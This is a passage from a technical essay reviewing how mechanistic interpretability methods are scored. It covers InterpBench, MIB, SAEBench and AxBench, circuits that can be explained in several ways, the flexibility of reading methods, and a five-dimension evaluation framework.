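Gupta and colleagues defend their benchmark, InterpBench, as a worst-case analysis. They argue that because its networks are tiny and each implements only one algorithm, a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on the largest language models. This is mostly convincing, but it assumes that the method failed because it is bad. A method that works well on ordinary networks could fail on these because their gradients are small. Success on InterpBench is even weaker evidence about large models, since its version of the Mary and John circuit is in a transformer with only six layers of four heads each.

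Such benchmarks still have some value despite the dilemma, because researchers can measure how unrepresentative their networks are. Gupta and colleagues began to do this by running ACDC on ordinary networks, compiled networks and their own, removing everything it rejected, and comparing how accurate the networks remained. Their own networks resembled the ordinary ones more closely than the compiled ones did. A more demanding check, like the one Hardt's group made with ImageNot, would test whether the ranking of methods on known networks predicts their ranking on ordinary models. That requires an independent measure for ordinary models, which is hard to find because CMD can give good scores to incorrect circuits.

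### When several explanations fit

Even perfect knowledge of a network would not always yield a single correct answer. Suppose a model has three attention heads that each add one point to the right name's score, and it writes that name if the score reaches two. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that produces the right name will find three: heads 1 and 2, heads 1 and 3, and heads 2 and 3. Removing any of these pairs makes the model fail. If a benchmark listed heads 1 and 2 as the answer, a method that returned heads 2 and 3 would lose half the marks for an equally good circuit.

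In 2025, Maxime Méloux and co-workers trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Sharkey and colleagues list cases in larger networks where different ways of explaining the same phenomenon gave different interpretations. They recommend checking an explanation with a different kind of method from the one that produced it. One team, for example, tested its explanation of the curve-detecting neurons in an image model by replacing them with hand-written substitutes based on that explanation.

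The problem is worse for variables, because the researcher also chooses how to read them from the activations. Denis Sutter and co-workers proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the reading method can be. On the Mary and John task, they also got a perfect score on swaps like MIB's with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, so the explanation was entirely in the reading method.

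This result matters for the leaderboard because the gains in finding variables in the 2025 competition came partly from non-linear reading methods, which are more flexible than the straight directions most earlier methods used. A score from a more flexible reading method is weaker evidence about the model than the same score from a simple one. The non-linear entries may well have found real structure that straight directions miss, and MIB's private test data offers some protection against simple memorisation. Even so, a fair leaderboard would need to limit the flexibility of reading methods or report it next to the score.

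More experiments can often rule out some of the competing explanations. If heads 1 and 2 were the whole mechanism, the model would fail without head 1. It doesn't, because heads 2 and 3 still supply two votes. The voting explanation correctly predicts what happens after removing any combination of heads. Scoring explanations by their predictions about many interventions would therefore be fairer than comparing them with one official list of parts.

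### What the scores revealed about sparse autoencoders

Scored comparisons have most influenced opinion about sparse autoencoders. Until 2024, researchers judged these mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few active features. Adam Karvonen and co-workers built SAEBench to check whether that measure predicted other results. They evaluated more than 200 autoencoders in eight ways, including whether editing features could remove a gender bias from a classifier. Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other tests. One design, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. SAEBench mostly tests usefulness and compares autoencoders with each other, so the best of them could still be less useful than a simpler tool.

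AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and co-workers published in January 2025, compared autoencoder features with simpler methods on two versions of Gemma 2. In one test, methods had to make the model write about a given concept while following instructions and writing fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, and autoencoder features scored 0.17. In the other test, methods had to detect whether a text contained a concept, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The features scored 0.70, while a direction found by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it scored 0.94.

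These tests measure usefulness. Losing to a prompt is little evidence about whether the features are real, because a prompt explains nothing about the network. The simple difference of averages, which did well at detection, also scored only 0.24 at steering.

In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported negative results from another test of usefulness. The team tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful requests, including kinds that were absent from the training data. An ordinary probe on the activations was nearly perfect. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of request. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. Because of these results, the team gave basic research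 on autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

MIB comes closer to a test of truth, since its scores depend on whether a feature plays the part in the model's computation that an explanation assigns to it. On the easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, Mueller and colleagues compared these ways of locating the answer letter:

| What the method looks for | Average over layers | Best layer |
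|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for this variable | 88% | 94% |
| Single neurons | 82% | 99% |
| Autoencoder features | 70% | 89% |
| The whole activation | 63% | 100% |

Autoencoder features did worse than the single neurons they were supposed to improve on. The result is similar for most other variables, although the gaps are often smaller. The best method had an advantage because it learned its directions from the hypothesis being tested.

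In the last column, copying the whole activation scored 100% in its best layer, although it requires no idea of which part of the activation holds the answer. Its average is low because in many layers the whole activation also carries the position of the right choice, and the test includes swaps where the answer and the position call for different outputs. If MIB ranked methods by their best layer instead of their average, the least informative method would rank first.

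In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov pointed out that a feature that is active when a text mentions dogs does not necessarily make the model write about dogs when amplified. Researchers had often chosen features by what activates them. Choosing them by their effect on the output made steering two to three times more effective, which made autoencoders competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. If the same gain applied to AxBench, the autoencoders' average score would rise from 0.17 to roughly 0.3 to 0.5, still well below the score for prompting.

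Kenny Peng and co-workers raised a more general objection the same year. The negative results all concern concepts that researchers had already chosen, and a tool trained on labelled examples should naturally do better on those. Autoencoders may be more valuable for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label, which a benchmark with a fixed list of concepts cannot measure.

Freiesleben and Zezulka would say that each conclusion needs its own assumptions. Concluding from these scores that autoencoders are a poor way to detect harmful requests requires assuming only that future requests will resemble the test requests. Concluding that their features aren't the ones the model uses also requires assuming that the model uses the researchers' concepts. The conclusion about detection is well supported, and several groups reached it independently, but the conclusion about the model's features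 is much less certain.

### Scoring without the right answer

Where nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still score the properties that a right answer ought to have. Barez and colleagues propose to do this in five ways at once. They complain that people currently judge autoencoders by reconstruction, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output, although all three can serve to steer a model. Their framework gives them common questions:

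| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which the parts have a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new seed, setting or wording? | Overlap between features from different seeds |
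| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers remove the parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

Several of these have simple formulas. If $M$ is the model's performance on a behaviour and $S$ is the proposed set of parts, then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{whole model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{whole model})}.$$

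In the example of the three voting heads, any pair scores a perfect 1 on both measures. So a circuit can pass the strictest version of these causal tests and still be only one of three equally good answers. Testing stability may expose the problem if the method returns a different pair when the seed changes, but not if it always returns the same pair. This is a good reason to use all five dimensions, although scoring well on them is not the same as knowing the answer.

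Human interpretability is the dimension closest to Douglas's demand that an explanation help people predict. Researchers measure it by asking people to predict what a model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation. If people are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation scores 0.15. Explanations that are merely persuasive should score badly, because a feeling of understanding does not help people predict a model's answers.

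Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines, not just favorable results. They don't combine the dimensions into one score, so the framework cannot produce a single ranking unless someone decides how to weigh, for instance, stability against completeness.

They also acknowledge other difficulties. Different formulas for the same dimension may be equally reasonable, and some of the proposed ones can give values far above 1 or below 0. No theory establishes how high a score must be for an explanation to count as good. Running every test on a large model may cost too much, and studies with people are slow and subjective. An explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor who uses the model. Scores also depend on the task, so a method that explains well how a model recalls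 facts may explain poorly how it reasons.
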